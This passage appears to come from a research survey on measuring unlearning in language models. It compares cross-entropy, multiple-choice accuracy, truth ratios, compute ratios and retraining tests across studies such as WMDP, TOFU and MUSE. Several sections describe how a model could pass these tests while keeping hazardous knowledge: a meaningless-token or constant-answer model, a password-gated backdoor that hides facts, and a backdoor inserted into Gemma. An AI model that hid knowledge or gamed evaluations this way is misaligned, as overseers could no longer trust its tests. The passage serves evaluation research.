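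new probability = d × old probability

and therefore

new cross-entropy = old cross-entropy − ln d

If d is 0.0067, cross-entropy rises by 5 nats, nearly as much as the 5.4 that Easley and Farquhar measured for LIRA on Gemma. The model produces the meaningless token more than 99% of the time, but every real token becomes less likely by the same factor. If C was four times as probable as B, it still is, so the model picks the same letter on every exam question and its accuracy doesn't change. Blocking the meaningless token and rescaling the other probabilities would bring back the original answers.

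A small change inside the model can cause this, such as adding about 19 to the meaningless token's raw score at a position where it had a one-in-a-million chance. The change could also be limited to questions about cybersecurity. Cross-entropy on the retain set would then stay flat, as it should after well-targeted unlearning, and only the exam score would show that the model had kept its knowledge.

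### Gibberish, refusals, rewording and overconfidence

High cross-entropy can mislead when a model answers in gibberish. Easley and Farquhar print a sample from an RMU model that begins "of the 'of' be the 'of' nature". Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, trained Llama 2 7B to give the tokens of TOFU's forget answers a probability of zero. Asked where Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's invented authors, was born, the model repeated "Honorable member" over and over. The correct answer, Karachi, is unlikely to come next in such a reply whether or not the model still connects her with the city. Asked about her books, the same model named two works on marine biology instead of the geology titles it had learned, which a model that knew nothing about her might also do. Cross-entropy would probably be high for both replies, and Yang counts both as successful unlearning.

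A refusal can raise cross-entropy more than forgetting does. In the earlier SSH example, the reference answer was "It uses port 22", and forgetting the port number raised the average from 0.40 to 1.16 nats. Suppose instead that the model learns to begin its replies with "Sorry", and the probability of "It" as the first token drops from 0.50 to 0.001. The cross-entropy on that token rises by 6.2 nats, which raises the average over five tokens by 1.24, to 1.64 nats. Yet the model still gives "22" a probability of 90% after "It uses port".

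*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that models trained to reply "I don't know" about some of the fictional writers in the TOFU dataset still retained the facts. The paper tests whether the models' probabilities for only the words that carry the facts resemble those of a model without the knowledge. For Phi-1.5 forgetting 10% of the data, the result was about 10⁻²⁷, where 1 would mean a match. This was practically the same as before unlearning. Five other methods, including gradient ascent, did little better on this test.

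Rewording has a similar effect. Before unlearning, Yang's model answered that Jaime Vasquez, an author in the retain set, was receptive to his fan base and met it through social media, book signings and conventions. After unlearning, it gave nearly the same answer, but with "readers and fans" and without the conventions. Most of the content survived, but the original wording had presumably become less likely. Style also affects cross-entropy through the first answer token, which it normally includes. A bug left this token out of Yang's training loss, and the results improved because the token mainly reflects how the model tends to begin a reply.

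Finally, a model can give the correct tokens less probability than a uniform guess would. For Gemma, this means an average cross-entropy above about 12.5 nats per token. When Easley and Farquhar used gradient difference against the backdoor that made Gemma write insecure code, cross-entropy on harmless code rose by 22.6 nats. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, and the model wrote insecure code about as often as before. Ignorance of programming cannot explain that rise, because a lack of knowledge would not make a model rule out the correct tokens.

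### A flat average can hide lost facts

Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and only two of them, or 5%, carry facts. Unlearning makes each of those two 3 nats worse, which means 20 times less likely. The average rises by

0.05 × 3 = 0.15 nats

and a researcher could easily read this as no change. The refusal in the SSH example raised the average eight times as much without removing anything. If the other 38 tokens also became slightly easier to predict, by 0.16 nats each, the average would not rise at all. That could happen if a method also trained the model on retain answers written in the same style.

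Rounding an average cross-entropy can also hide large changes on a few tokens. Easley and Farquhar report that LIRA and RMU changed cross-entropy on general computing answers by 0.0, which covers any rise below 0.05. If 5% of the tokens carry the facts, cross-entropy on each of those tokens could have risen by almost 1 nat, making it almost 2.7 times less likely. There is no sign that this happened, but the rounded averages would not show it.

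Cross-entropy may rise only slightly when a model gets worse at solving math problems. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent on selected parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to try to remove its skill at geometry, number theory and counting problems. The number of problems it solved fell from 45 to 37 out of 150, a statistically significant drop, but cross-entropy on the reference solutions rose by only 0.012 nats.

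Cross-entropy on the short final answers fell, and the final answer became no less likely for any of the eight problems that the model newly got wrong. Gradient ascent on all the weights widened the gap between accuracy and likelihood. The model solved only 22 problems, but the tokens of the correct final answers became about 2.7 times more likely on average. If a model is given the reference solution before its probability for the final answer is calculated, it can take the result from the working without solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor the likelihood of the answer is enough by itself.

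Easley and Farquhar's reasoning about flat scores still holds in principle, since losing facts raises the average cross-entropy if nothing else changes. But a flat average is strong evidence that the model has kept the facts only when they make up enough of the answer for their loss to raise the average noticeably.

### Ways to isolate the facts

One remedy is to score only the tokens that carry the facts. Miao and colleagues show why with two replies to a question about who wrote Harry Potter. The correct reply, "J.K. Rowling is their author", shares fewer words with the reference answer than an incorrect full sentence naming "Jhon" does. To find the important words, they have GPT-4o mini turn each answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and list the words that belong in the blanks. They checked 200 of the results for the forget set by hand, and 97% were right.

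In the SSH example, the only such token is "22". Its score rises by 3.8 nats if the model forgets the port number but doesn't change if the model merely refuses to answer. Scoring only these tokens also restores the full 3 nats in the 40-token example. This method doesn't help with the meaningless token, which makes all words less likely, including factual ones.

Comparing a true answer with an altered one does solve that problem. TOFU's truth ratio is a measure of this kind. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, use the version

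truth ratio = p(true answer) / (p(true answer) + p(altered answer))

where the altered answer has a similar structure but is wrong. The true answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data, which makes recitation less useful. If p is the typical probability per token, with 0.4 for the true answer and 0.1 for the altered one, the ratio is 0.8. Multiplying both by 0.0067 leaves it at 0.8. A model with no preference scores 0.5.

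TOFU's original version of the ratio, as Dorna and colleagues describe it, divides the smaller of the true and false answers' probabilities by the larger. It is therefore 0.25 whether the true answer is four times as probable as the false one or the reverse. This suits a privacy test, because an unusually low probability for the true answer relative to the false one can also reveal that the model was once trained on the data. TOFU bases its statistical comparison with a reference model on these ratios.

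The truth ratio shares a weakness with multiple-choice exams, since both depend on the wrong answers. If the altered answer is implausible, a model without knowledge of the subject will still assign a higher probability to the true one. If training makes one false answer more likely, the ratio falls even when the probability of the true answer is unchanged.

A third approach subtracts the change in cross-entropy on retain text from the change on forget text, using retain text with a similar style, length and density of facts. This removes the effect of general damage, but not of gibberish or refusals that occur only on the forget subject. The table shows the result of applying each remedy to the constructed examples, assuming that the true and altered answers begin with the same word and that the refusals and lost facts are limited to the forget subject.

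| Change in the model | Average cross-entropy | Factual tokens only | Truth ratio | Average minus change on retain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless token on every subject | +5.0 | +5.0 | No change | 0 |
| Meaningless token on the forget subject only | +5.0 | +5.0 | No change | +5.0 |
| Refusal of the SSH question | +1.2 | 0 | No change | +1.2 |
| Facts lost in 5% of the tokens | +0.15 | +3.0 | Moves towards 0.5 | +0.15 |

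Miao and colleagues combine two of these ideas in a measure called DCUE. They collect the model's probabilities for the factual tokens in the forget set and compare them with those of the open model it was built from, which never saw the private data. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. They then calculate the same gap on similar questions that neither model has trained on, and subtract it:

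corrected gap = forget gap − min(validation gap, forget gap)

A statistical test turns the corrected gap into a score, with 1 for complete unlearning.

The subtraction has a serious flaw if researchers use DCUE alone. If a model has broken down and gives every factual token a probability near zero, the forget gap and the validation gap will both be large. They cancel, so the broken model scores close to 1.

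### Training on the measure

Cross-entropy is informative about a model's knowledge when knowledge is the main thing that changes it. This is roughly true in ordinary training, where a model predicts answers on a subject better as it learns more about it. It becomes less true when a method trains the model to reach a particular cross-entropy. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction moves cross-entropy toward that target fastest, and raising the probability of a few irrelevant tokens can do this without removing any facts.

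Yang's method shows that hitting such a target is different from becoming ignorant. At each position in a forget answer, it sets the probability of the correct token to zero in the model's own distribution, rescales the rest and trains the model to match the result. If the correct token is "Karachi", the remaining probability might go to other cities, much as it would in a model that was never trained on text about Hina Ameen. But the method does the same to words such as "was" and "in", which any competent model can predict. This probably contributes to the gibberish. In TOFU's comparison with a reference model, where 1 means indistinguishable, Yang's best result was 0.16 for forgetting 1% of the data, 0.002 for 5% and about 0.00000001 for 10%.

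Dorna and colleagues found that gradient difference goes too far in the same way. They combined four measures of remaining knowledge into a forgetting score, on which the original model scored 0 and a model trained without the forget data scored 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97, and another method, SimNPO, scored 0.32. A researcher who took higher scores to mean better unlearning would rank gradient difference first, even though SimNPO came much closer to the model trained without the forget data.

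The same thing happens with multiple-choice scores. A model trained to reach 25% accuracy can easily do so by learning to answer A every time. Feng and colleagues showed that optimising the prompt can also raise the score. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology exam until it had memorised the answers, then used seven of the questions to search for a string of text that improved the copy's score. Putting that string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 40% to 54%. The original model's weights had not changed, so the gain cannot mean that it had learned more biology.

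Choosing settings by their score on a measure is like training on that measure, but with a weaker effect. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method and chose among them by forgetting and retained ability, so the winning scores benefit from selection. They note that researchers haven't agreed on which measures to use for choosing a model and which to reserve for the final evaluation. A measure is most informative when it wasn't used to train the model, choose its settings or decide when to stop.

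### Tests of the measures themselves

To test measures of forgetting, researchers need models that are known to have learned, or not learned, particular facts. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented as questions and answers or in other forms, such as biographies. They trained another 30 on similar text without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is how often it correctly ranks a pair of models, one from each group, as in the activation-patching test described earlier.

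They also calculated each measure's robustness, using models from eight unlearning methods. A robust measure should not show knowledge returning when the weights are stored less precisely, and its score should not recover faster after retraining than it does in a model that never saw the facts. The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness. The table gives seven of the twelve measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
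|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Loss compared with unseen examples | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength measures how little of the reference answer a researcher must give the model before it completes the rest word for word. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first, given the earlier ones. The probability of the reference answer, the metric closest to free-response cross-entropy, ranked ninth out of twelve metrics for faithfulness and near the middle overall.

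The last row supports subtracting the change on matched text. Its metric also uses the model's loss, but measures whether the loss is lower on forget examples than on similar examples the model has never seen. This comparison raises faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.93, and the truth ratio, which compares true and altered answers, does better still. Both metrics detect knowledge well in ordinary models, but they are less robust than plain probability and so less dependable after unlearning.

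Extraction strength also performed best in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2024). They applied four unlearning methods to two models at three sizes of forget set and calculated several scores before and after an attack. The attacks were jailbreaks, further training, reading predictions from the model's middle layers, and replacing 5% of the tokens in the text with random ones. They argue that a good measure should rank models in much the same order before and after an attack, so the two sets of scores should be strongly correlated.

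In tests by Wang and colleagues, extraction strength was the most stable metric under further training and attacks on the middle layers, while ROUGE was the least stable under further training. Perplexity, which rises with cross-entropy, was unstable when they read the middle layers, and its scores before and after the attack were negatively correlated on the retain data. But they did not use models whose knowledge was already known, so their test measures only stability, and a metric that reflected the same superficial habit before and after an attack would do well.

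Neither study resolves the problem of the meaningless token. A model that always ranks that token first would score zero on both extraction strength and exact memorisation, as if it had forgotten everything. These leading measures would mislead even more than cross-entropy, and only comparisons between answers, such as the truth ratio or the exam, would show that the model still had the knowledge.

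Both studies also leave out multiple-choice accuracy. Miao and colleagues include it in their test, which checks whether a measure gives the best possible score to a model retrained without the forget data and the worst possible score to one that has not unlearned anything. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.64 and 0.63 out of 1 on these two checks for Phi-1.5, and 0.82 and 0.58 for Llama 2 7B. DCUE scored 1 on all four, but its output is a p-value, which jumps to nearly 0 or 1 when a difference is clear. It can therefore separate the two extremes perfectly and still be a poor measure of partial unlearning, such as when a model has forgotten half the facts. Miao and colleagues did not test average cross-entropy, so none of the three studies shows whether average cross-entropy or multiple-choice accuracy detects knowledge better.

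### The case for keeping cross-entropy

Easley and Farquhar proposed cross-entropy as a check alongside accuracy, and wrote only that a steady value "suggests" superficial unlearning. The two measures cover some of each other's weaknesses, because multiple-choice accuracy can detect a model that prefers a meaningless token and cross-entropy can detect one that always gives the same answer.

Cross-entropy also takes little compute, because the model processes each reference answer only once. For extraction strength, the model has to complete the answer from different starting points, and grading answers requires a judge that someone has to check, as Fan and colleagues did. Because cross-entropy is continuous, it can show a partial loss of knowledge before any exam answer changes.

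Much of the risk of being misled comes from reporting only the average cross-entropy. Computing it already produces a probability for every token, so researchers can report a separate figure for the factual tokens without running the model again. A truth ratio takes only a few more runs, one for the paraphrased answer and one for each altered answer.

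## How far should accuracy fall and cross-entropy rise?

A method that removed the dangerous knowledge in WMDP and nothing else would leave most models scoring above 25%. The 25% target assumes that every question requires that knowledge and that a model without it can only guess. But the biology options contain clues, and some of the cybersecurity questions are harmless. If a share h of an exam is harmless, the target is

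h × accuracy on the harmless questions + (1 − h) × accuracy of an ignorant model on the rest

### The floor on the cybersecurity exam

To estimate h, Easley and Farquhar had people rate a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions. They judged 20 of them harmless, including one that asks which command changes the permissions of a file and another that asks which program compresses files. Gemma scored 58% on the whole exam before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

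(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

The 58% is probably too low for such basic questions, and Gemma correctly answers all three harmless examples printed in the paper. If it got all 20 harmless questions right and guessed on the other 108, it would score (27 + 20) / 128, or about 37%. To score 25% overall, it would have to do no better than guessing on the harmless questions too, such as how to change a file's permissions.

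These figures are uncertain. The sample had 20 harmless questions out of 128, so the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put the upper figure between 33% and 42%. The calculation also assumes that the dangerous questions contain no clues to the answers. If clues let a model without the relevant knowledge score 30% on them, the range of 30% to 37% would rise to 34% to 41%.

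Total accuracy can be within the range even if a method didn't remove the right knowledge. LIRA left Gemma at 37%, which fits a model that answers every harmless question correctly and guesses on the dangerous ones. It also fits a model that gets 58% of the harmless questions and 33% of the dangerous ones right, having lost some harmless knowledge and kept some dangerous knowledge. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups of questions would distinguish these cases.

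### Do the questions match the documents?

If WMDP's documents don't contain the answers to its questions, a method could erase everything a model learned from the documents and barely change its score. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SHRED* by searching the documents for uncommon words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

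A shared word is weak evidence that a document teaches the answer. Hu and colleagues looked at five of the cybersecurity matches and found only one in which the document was really related to the question, because it explained a very similar command. In another match, the answer was about a special character in a password, but the document used the word "specially" in a passage about attacking a phone's graphics memory. They did not inspect any biology matches, and a word such as "protein" would appear in almost any collection of biology papers.

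The estimate that the documents teach the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions is based on one real connection among five matches. Five matches are too few to support such a precise figure, especially when they are simply the first five. The true rate among matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The share of questions whose answers the documents teach could also exceed the stated upper limit of 46.1%, because the search misses facts that a document states in other words and short answers such as chmod, the command for changing file permissions.

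Even so, the low overlap helps to explain a large difference between methods. SHRED, the unlearning method that Hu and colleagues propose, lowers the probability of the least predictable words in each forget document and leaves the rest alone. It cut cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. Gemma's original score was 33 points above chance, so if unlearning affected only the 46.1% of questions with a shared word, and Gemma was equally good at both groups, accuracy could fall by at most

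0.461 × 33 ≈ 15 points

LIRA lowered accuracy by 21 points and RMU by 24. Both must have affected answers that the documents probably don't contain, which makes sense for methods that act on a whole subject.

Whether that is a success depends on the goal. A developer who wants to remove offensive cybersecurity as a subject needs the effect to spread beyond the documents. If the developer only wants the model to behave as though it had never read those documents, the right score may be close to the original one. Some questions also test reasoning more than recall. Two of the five that Hu and colleagues inspected are about what a given program does, and a model could work that out from the code even if the documents contained nothing like it. Reducing accuracy on such questions to chance may require damaging the model's ability to read code.

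### What filtered models score on biology

The best way to find the right target is to test a model that was never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models come close to this for biological threats. They score about 40% on the full WMDP biology exam, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. On the robust subset, the more heavily filtered model scores about 34%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered one.

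Some unlearned models score far below 40% on the full exam. Fan and colleagues' RMU and NPO versions of Llama 3 8B got 27% and 28%. Llama started from a higher score than O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, so a version of it without knowledge of the subject would probably have scored at least 40%. Most of the drop below 40% must have come from something other than losing that knowledge, such as a bias towards one answer letter or damage to the model's general abilities.

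Filtered models are imperfect references too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A model trained on the rest has missed much harmless biology, which could lower its score, and has still seen a little hazardous material, which could raise it.

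### Why cross-entropy has no natural target

For accuracy, researchers can start from the score expected from guessing and adjust it for clues and harmless questions. Guessing is a less useful starting point for cross-entropy, because giving every token in Gemma's vocabulary equal probability yields about 12.5 nats, the level expected of a model that hasn't learned English. A model never trained on text about computer security could still predict "It uses port" as the start of an answer about ports, and most of the words around the missing fact.

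After unlearning, cross-entropy should match that of a model that never learned the subject. That level depends on how much of the text such a model can predict from general language and neighbouring subjects. If cross-entropy stays below it, some knowledge probably remains. A rise above it suggests damage or suppression.

Hu and colleagues make this comparison on MUSE, a benchmark in which one forget set consists of chapters from Harry Potter. They use a reference model trained without those chapters and report the average probability that each model gives to correct answers. Higher probabilities correspond to lower cross-entropy.

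| Model | Answers to forget | Answers to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.594 | 0.669 |
| Reference model | 0.289 | 0.745 |
| SimNPO | 0.298 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 0.250 | 0.446 |
| SHRED | 0.237 | 0.519 |
| Gradient difference | 0.219 | 0.372 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.030 | 0.196 |
| RMU | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The reference model gives the correct answers an average probability of 0.289, which is about half the original model's and far above zero. RMU gives the lowest probability, but it also lost everything it was supposed to keep. SimNPO comes closest to the reference on the forget answers, though it too lost much of the knowledge it should have kept.

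Hu and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the forgetting score is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the reference model's and the score on knowledge to keep is at least 0.6 times the reference model's. On this benchmark, the forgetting score must be between 0.09 and 0.43, and the score on knowledge to keep must be at least 0.447. SHRED and SimNPO pass, while NPO fails by 0.001. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but setting both a lower and an upper limit on the forgetting score is better than rewarding every further drop.

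The reference model was trained for this benchmark without the chapters, but it is a version of Llama 2, whose original training data presumably included a great deal about Harry Potter. A model trained on no text about Harry Potter would probably give the answers a lower probability.

### Turning a loss into an amount of training

A rise of half a nat can mean very different things. Early in training, a model's loss (its cross-entropy on the text it is learning from) falls quickly, and later the same improvement takes far more computation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore restate each loss as a share of the training that an ordinary model would need to reach it. They call this the compute ratio:

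compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline model)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. L is a curve fitted to its loss on one subject during training, and L⁻¹ gives the training step at which that curve reaches a given loss.

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology text is 3.00 nats after 40% of training and 2.74 at the end. A model trained without virology papers has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. Its compute ratio is 0.4, because it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 40% of the way through training. The finished baseline's loss is only 0.26 nats lower, but that improvement took the last 60% of its training.

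Roland and colleagues developed the ratio to test GRAM, a method that gives a model a small extra module for each sensitive subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into the module. A developer can then remove the subject by deleting its module. In one experiment, they trained small models on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which could be removed. They compared GRAM with filtered models, which were trained without the removed topics. The table gives average compute ratios.

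| Method | 44 general topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered models (the reference) | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The filtered models, which were trained on no stories about the removed topics, predicted such stories as well as the baseline did after 78% of its training. A story about a deadline uses much the same language as any other children's story, so the filtered models could learn most of that language from the stories that remained.

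MaxEnt and DEMix miss the target in opposite directions. MaxEnt unlearns by making a trained model more uncertain about the forget text. Its ratio of 0.84 means that the model still predicted the removed topics better than models that had never read about them, so some knowledge probably remained. DEMix trains a separate module for each topic without a large shared one. Its ratio of 0.26 is the lowest in the table, but this doesn't show better unlearning, because the model did just as badly on the topics it was supposed to know. Roland and colleagues explain that each module had to learn basic language from very little data.

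Their stated ideal is a compute ratio of zero on removed subjects. This is the wrong target for ignorance, because a model with a ratio of zero would predict the text no better than an untrained model, so it would have lost its grasp of ordinary English whenever the subject came up. The target does make sense for a developer who wants a model to be as useless as possible on a subject.

### Biology on Wikipedia

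A model has much more to get wrong when the subject it doesn't know is technical. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. One model was trained without the biology articles. Another was trained without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They compared both with a model trained using their own method, SGTM, which confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small set of weights and sets those weights to zero after training.

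They convert losses to computation in a slightly different way. They trained ordinary models of four sizes on all the data and fitted

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation and α and β are constants for each group of subjects. They then calculated how much computation an ordinary model would need to match each loss. The table gives the results as a percentage of what the full-size ordinary model used.

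| Text | Biology removed | Biology and related subjects removed | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The filtered models predict biology about as well as an ordinary model trained with a twentieth of the computation. They do slightly better than an ordinary model on culture and history because they spent the saved training time on those subjects. Removing related subjects as well hardly changes the result for biology, but it greatly changes the results for medicine and chemistry. Anyone using a filtered model as a reference therefore has to decide which related subjects it should know.

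SGTM did worse on biology than both filtered reference models. It may have removed more knowledge than filtering did, since the filtered models still learned some biology from articles on other subjects. But the gap may also overstate how much SGTM removed. SGTM did slightly worse than an ordinary model on general subjects too, and when Shilov and colleagues trained both models further, its biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model filtered only for biology. They take this as a sign that SGTM had erased some of the knowledge only superficially. Both explanations are probably partly right.

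Another of their experiments converts loss into an equivalent amount of training data. They trained ordinary models on English stories with increasing amounts of Spanish added, and measured how well each one predicted Spanish. An SGTM model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish not labelled as Spanish predicted the language only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. For a developer worried about a dangerous subject, an equivalent amount of training data is easier to interpret than a number of nats.

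### Limits of the reference figures

The filtered models' result on removed subjects was 78% for children's stories and about 5% for biology. The two calculations differ in detail, but most of the gap must come from how much each subject depends on knowledge specific to it, so a target set for one subject can't be used for another.

It can't be carried over from a small model to a large one either. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones gain more from text on the subject itself. In a post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, but their ratio is lower because the baseline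 has improved even more.

A poorly filtered reference model makes unlearning look better than it is. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, the filtered model learned from the unlabelled virology and cybersecurity papers, and its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. An unlearned model that matched it would have kept a good deal of knowledge about those subjects.

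Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Roland and colleagues note that it usually predicts performance on practical tasks well but "may not give a complete picture". They did not test whether a model without the virology module was worse at helping someone with virology. Shilov and colleagues make a similar point, and their models were too small for a test such as WMDP to be meaningful. Because accuracy and cross-entropy can diverge widely after unlearning, a model could match a reference on one but be far from it on the other, so the reference needs to be measured on both.

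### Without a reference model

A proper reference for Gemma or Llama would be a model of the same size trained from scratch on filtered data, which few researchers can afford. To set a target for accuracy, they can rate a sample of the questions, as Easley and Farquhar did, but preferably a larger sample. With 500 questions, the uncertainty in the upper end of the target range would be about half as large as with 128. They can also test an existing filtered model, as Ling and colleagues did with one from O'Brien and colleagues. That model will differ from the unlearned one in other ways, so its score is a rough guide. If the two models tokenize text differently, researchers should compare cross-entropy per byte.

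Another option is to train small models of several sizes, with and without the subject, and extrapolate the trend to the large model. Because the compute ratio on removed subjects falls as models get larger, a target taken directly from a small model would let a large one keep too much of the subject.

An easier approach, based on the idea behind TOFU, is to write questions and answers about invented software in the same style as the real ones and measure the original model's cross-entropy on them. Because the model is fluent and knows the general subject but can't know these facts, the result would show roughly how high cross-entropy should rise when only the specific facts are missing. This estimate would probably be a little too high, because a model can sometimes infer real facts from related knowledge, but not arbitrary invented ones.

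Whatever the target, the measurement should first be corrected for tokens that have become absurdly likely or unlikely. Shilov and colleagues do this by adding an adjustable number to each token's raw score, the same number wherever the token could appear. They choose these numbers to minimise

forget loss + 100 × retain loss

If unlearning has moved most of the probability to a stray symbol, the correction can lower that symbol's probability without raising cross-entropy on the retain text, where the symbol never appears. The correction would also undo much of the effect of beginning every answer with "Sorry". The reference model needs the same correction, because it also fits a model to the word frequencies of the forget text.

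Even without a reference for comparison, LIRA's rises in cross-entropy are too large to be explained by lost knowledge alone. Gemma's cross-entropy on the cybersecurity answers rose by 5.4 nats. Since cross-entropy can't be negative, it ended at 5.4 or higher, well above the limit of 3 that Easley and Farquhar set for the retain set. LLaMA's rose by 10.5 nats, and guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would give about 11.8. A model that had never studied cybersecurity would still predict the ordinary English in those answers. RMU's smaller rises of 1.7 and 1.2 nats are closer to what ignorance might produce, although RMU's gibberish could also explain them.

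## Does passing both tests show that the knowledge is gone?

A model can pass both tests and still contain all the knowledge it had before unlearning. Easley and Farquhar concede that this may be true of models trained with LIRA, which changes only 16 of Gemma's 42 layers on the cybersecurity task.

Easley and Farquhar found the direction that, before unlearning, best separated Gemma's internal representations of cybersecurity questions from those of general computing questions. After LIRA, the two groups almost coincided along that direction, but after RMU they did not. LIRA therefore seems to remove the signal that later layers used to tell the two kinds of question apart. This result does not show whether the facts are still in the weights.

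Researchers could easily build a model that passes both tests without losing any facts. For example, they could train it to answer A whenever it sees lettered options, and to put most of its probability on a stray symbol when it gets an open question about cybersecurity. Its accuracy would be 25%, its cross-entropy on the forget answers would rise by several nats, and its cross-entropy on the retain set would stay the same. Researchers would have to do more than read this model's answers to find out what it knows.

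### How a retraining test works

In a retraining test, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the lost performance returns. In the most informative version, they split the forgotten facts into two groups, train the model on one, and test it on the other. If knowing the facts in the first group doesn't help in guessing those in the second, this training cannot have taught the model the held-out answers. If the model now gets them right, they were still in its weights after unlearning.

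Training on some of the questions can reveal remaining knowledge when unlearning has suppressed a whole subject through a single behavior, such as always choosing A. If the constant-answer model were trained on a few hundred questions with their correct letters, it would stop always choosing A and would answer the held-out questions correctly too. A model that had lost the subject would also stop always choosing A, but it could only guess at the held-out answers.

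Recovering knowledge through retraining is strong evidence that it survived, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so recovering some would not recover the others. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a more worrying possibility. If someone found a way to make models resist further training, a model might "forget" hazardous facts on every prompt except those containing a password. The facts would still be in the weights, but a retraining test would miss them.

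### Facts that came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts. The model had learned three of them in its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. They split MMLU so that the training and test questions came from different subjects. The fourth set was the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model.

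They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and chose settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. To measure how much came back, they used

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

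On all three sets from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Correct guesses inflate this rate somewhat. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 53%, regaining 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or about 80%. Deeb and Roger also report the best result from 36 combinations of training settings, which probably adds a few points. Both effects are far too small to explain the recovery.

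Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the event years, even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the forgotten years.

The result was different for the invented birth years, where the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A Llama model that had never learned about these people scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Since the original model cannot have scored more than 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means a score below 35%, which is hardly better than that Llama model's. These two methods may have removed most of the birth years, so the test does not find hidden knowledge in every model.

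Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short, late phase of training are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors in such a phase, so if Deeb and Roger are right, success on TOFU may be weak evidence that the same method would work on subjects such as cybersecurity.

They also tested a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze that half, so the layers that had learned the birth years could not change, and applied gradient difference to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the people to be forgotten, compared with 82% on the people to be kept. After retraining on some of the forgotten people, the model scored 83% on the rest. LIRA also leaves many layers untouched, so the same test would be a natural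 check on it, but Easley and Farquhar do not report one.

### How fast a model relearns

Researchers can also retrain a model on the forget subject and measure how long it takes to catch up. This training teaches the subject, so every model will eventually improve, and only the speed is informative. Deeb and Roger object that the speed means little without a baseline. Shilov and colleagues include a baseline in their Wikipedia experiment: models that never trained on the biology articles. They retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

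| Model | Steps to catch up | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtered: biology removed | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtered: biology and related subjects removed | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million tokens |

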